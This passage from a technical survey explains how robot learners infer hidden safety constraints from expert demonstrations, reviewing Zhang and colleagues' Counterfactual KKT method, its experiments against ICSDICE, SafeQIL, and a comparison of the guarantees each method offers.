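J = r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1}) + γ^H V*(x_H),

where x₀ = x_i and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. V*(x_H) is the highest reward that any *safe* continuation from x_H can earn in the remaining time. If no safe continuation exists, V* is minus infinity.

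The lemma states that if the expert's trajectory is the best safe one, and an alternative has a higher J than the expert's controls, then the alternative breaks the constraint at least once during the window. The proof is by contradiction:

- The expert's trajectory is optimal, so the rest of it is the best safe continuation from x_i. J for the expert's controls is therefore the most that anyone can safely earn from there.
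- Suppose an alternative has a higher J and never breaks the constraint during the window. Its J can't be minus infinity, so a safe continuation exists from x_H.
- Joining the alternative to the best such continuation gives a completely safe trajectory from x_i that earns more than the expert's. This contradicts the first step.

Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison as a practical filter because the learner has only estimates of the dynamics and of V*, and because the expert may not be globally optimal.

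#### Why the learner has to look past the window

An example on the five-by-two grid shows what V* does. The wreck is now at (4,1), and the expert follows demonstration B, which is still optimal. We compare the expert's first two moves, to (2,2) and (3,2), with an alternative that goes to (2,1) and (3,1). Every cell in this comparison is safe.

| Cost after the window | Expert | Alternative | Does the learner keep the alternative? |
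|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2.41 | 2 | Yes, wrongly |
| Cheapest continuation, safe or not | 4.83 | 4 | Yes, wrongly |
| Cheapest safe continuation | 4.83 | 4.83 | No |

The comparison is correct only if the learner uses the cost of the cheapest safe continuation as the later cost. If the learner leaves out the later cost, the alternative looks better because it postpones the detour. If the learner allows unsafe continuations, the alternative looks better because it can go on through the wreck, and the learner wrongly places inside the window a violation that happens afterwards.

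In practice, the learner estimates V* by training a network to predict how much reward the experts went on to earn from each state they visited. These rewards come from safe trajectories, so the estimate is reasonable near the demonstrations. In states no expert visited, the network has to extrapolate, and it cannot output the value of minus infinity that the lemma relies on.

#### From one violation to an average

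The lemma only says that a kept rollout contains at least one violation. The training loss asks for much more:

loss = max(m − average of ĉ over the rollout, 0)²,

where m is a positive margin. This pushes up ĉ equally hard at every step of the rollout. If a rollout spends four steps in the unsafe set and twenty on safe ground that no expert visited, the twenty safe states get the same push as the four unsafe ones.

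Zhang and colleagues choose the average because it gives the network a smoother and denser training signal than a single step would. They also point out that most states in the kept rollouts are unsafe in their experiments, but this depends on the task and does not follow from the lemma.

The other half of the loss counteracts the first by penalising positive values of ĉ on demonstrated states, and it uses simplified KKT conditions to place the boundary. Zhang and colleagues simplify the conditions by applying them to one step at a time. When they tried applying them to whole trajectories, training broke down on two of the locomotion tasks and performance collapsed on the others.

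Both halves are necessary. The network ranked states by danger well when trained on the rollouts alone, but it marked every test state as unsafe. Training on the KKT part alone made it too permissive on four of the five tasks.

The filter has no margin for an inefficient expert. If the two-step vehicle from earlier stops at (2, 0.1) on an empty plane, every waypoint within 0.1 of (2, 0) still looks better than the expert's. However, other demonstrations that pass through the same area can now outweigh a few such errors, because the loss is an average over many rollouts.

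#### Testing the premise

Zhang and colleagues hid the true constraints of five simulated locomotion tasks from the learner, then checked the kept rollouts against those constraints. The last column shows how often states in the benchmark's suboptimal recordings break the constraint.

| Robot and hidden limit | Kept rollouts with a violation | Unsafe states in kept rollouts | Unsafe states in suboptimal recordings |
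|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 100% | 85% | 23% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 92% | 75% | 55% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 95% | 87% | 49% |
| Walker, forward speed | 100% | 97% | 74% |

These figures suggest that false labels are uncommon, but they don't show that comparing rewards makes the labels accurate. Showing this would require the same figures for the rollouts the learner rejected, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. On the ant with limited joint speeds, every kept rollout broke the limit at its first step. Random jerks of that size might break it whether or not they earned more reward.

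There is some evidence that comparing rollouts with the expert helps. When the learner kept the best 25% of rollouts whether or not they beat the expert, the final policy committed more violations on all five tasks, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The diagnostic also uses predicted states, so a rollout counts as a violation if the network predicts that the robot would enter the unsafe set, even if the real robot would not.

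#### Mazes

In four two-dimensional mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as the area both cover divided by the area either covers. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425. ICSDICE also had 7,000 steps of suboptimal data that Counterfactual KKT did not use.

For this comparison, the researchers marked each method's highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe. This is fair to methods with different score scales, but it tests how well they rank positions more than how well they set the boundary between safe and unsafe.

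They then planned routes with each map. Routes based on the Counterfactual KKT maps spent 4% to 9% of their steps in the unsafe region, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the share of unsafe steps reached 6% in one maze because the controller sometimes cut corners.

The maze experts followed shortest paths on a grid, and a simple controller kept them on course. They were probably not exactly optimal for the reward the learner received, so the result is also modest evidence that the method can work with imperfect demonstrations.

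#### Locomotion, and the damage from a learned reward

On the locomotion tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each learned constraint and counted how many of its 1,000 steps broke the true limit. Two further versions of Counterfactual KKT replaced the true reward with a neural network's estimate.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward, slopes matched |
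|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the true reward, Counterfactual KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task. Its violation rates were still not small for a safety constraint, since the walker broke its speed limit on about one step in thirteen. The results also vary a lot between runs. For the ant with a speed limit, ICSDICE's standard deviation was larger than its mean.

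The demonstrations used to train the constraint were all safe, but the policies in this test also learned from 200,000 steps of suboptimal data, after the constraint had filtered out the steps it classified as unsafe. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a robot could learn the whole task from safe data alone.

Replacing the true reward with an estimate increased violations by a factor of 1.9 to 5.8 and made the results worse than ICSDICE's on two tasks. A network can predict the size of the reward accurately but still get its slope wrong, and the KKT conditions depend on the slope. Training the network to match the slopes as well reduced the damage on every task. But this training required the slopes of the true reward, and someone who had those would have little need to estimate the reward.

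When the general form of the constraint is known, Zhang and colleagues replace the rollouts with a KKT program that uses the learned dynamics. From a single demonstration, the program estimated the half-cheetah's position limit as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. Its estimate for the ant was −2.05 instead of −3, which wrongly excludes some safe positions.

### Capping the value of an untried action

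*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which learns the value of each action in each state without trying to recover the constraint. This value combines the action's expected reward with the chance of staying in safe states.

When the agent is in a state that doesn't resemble the demonstrations, SafeQIL finds the closest demonstrated state and uses the value of the expert's action there as a cap on the agent's value estimate. Training penalises only the part of the estimate above the cap. A shortcut through unfamiliar states is therefore no longer valued above the expert's route, and the method doesn't need to classify the shortcut as safe or unsafe.

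This avoids false labels, but an agent that learns from a habitual driver will still tend to undervalue the better route. The values also combine safety with the reward for one task, so another robot with a different goal couldn't reuse them as a constraint. And SafeQIL learns partly from the agent's own attempts, which may be unsafe.

### Guarantees and tolerance compared

Chou and colleagues' program can prove that a particular cell is unsafe, but none of the later methods can. Those methods differ in what they offer instead.

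| Method | What the theory still guarantees | Demonstrator errors it can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Marked cells are unsafe, if all the premises hold | Excess cost up to a known δ |
| Scobee and Sastry | A minimum share of the probability that the best set of constraints would remove | Random inefficiency, but no violations |
| *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* | A policy about as safe as the expert that earns at least as much | Any inefficiency; the policy may repeat violations |
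| Peng and Billard | Nothing about the learned constraint | Excess cost up to a chosen δ |
| Zhang and colleagues | A violation in each kept rollout, if the expert is optimal and the dynamics and future value are exact | Occasional errors that other data outweigh |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Nothing about where the constraint lies | Inefficiency, which the agent may partly copy |

A more tolerant learner usually needs more data. If there is a wreck at (3,1) and the driver is optimal, the integer program proves the wreck is there from demonstration A alone. Scobee and Sastry's model, with β = 1, needs four independent detours before the recordings are more than twenty times as likely with the wreck as with an empty road.
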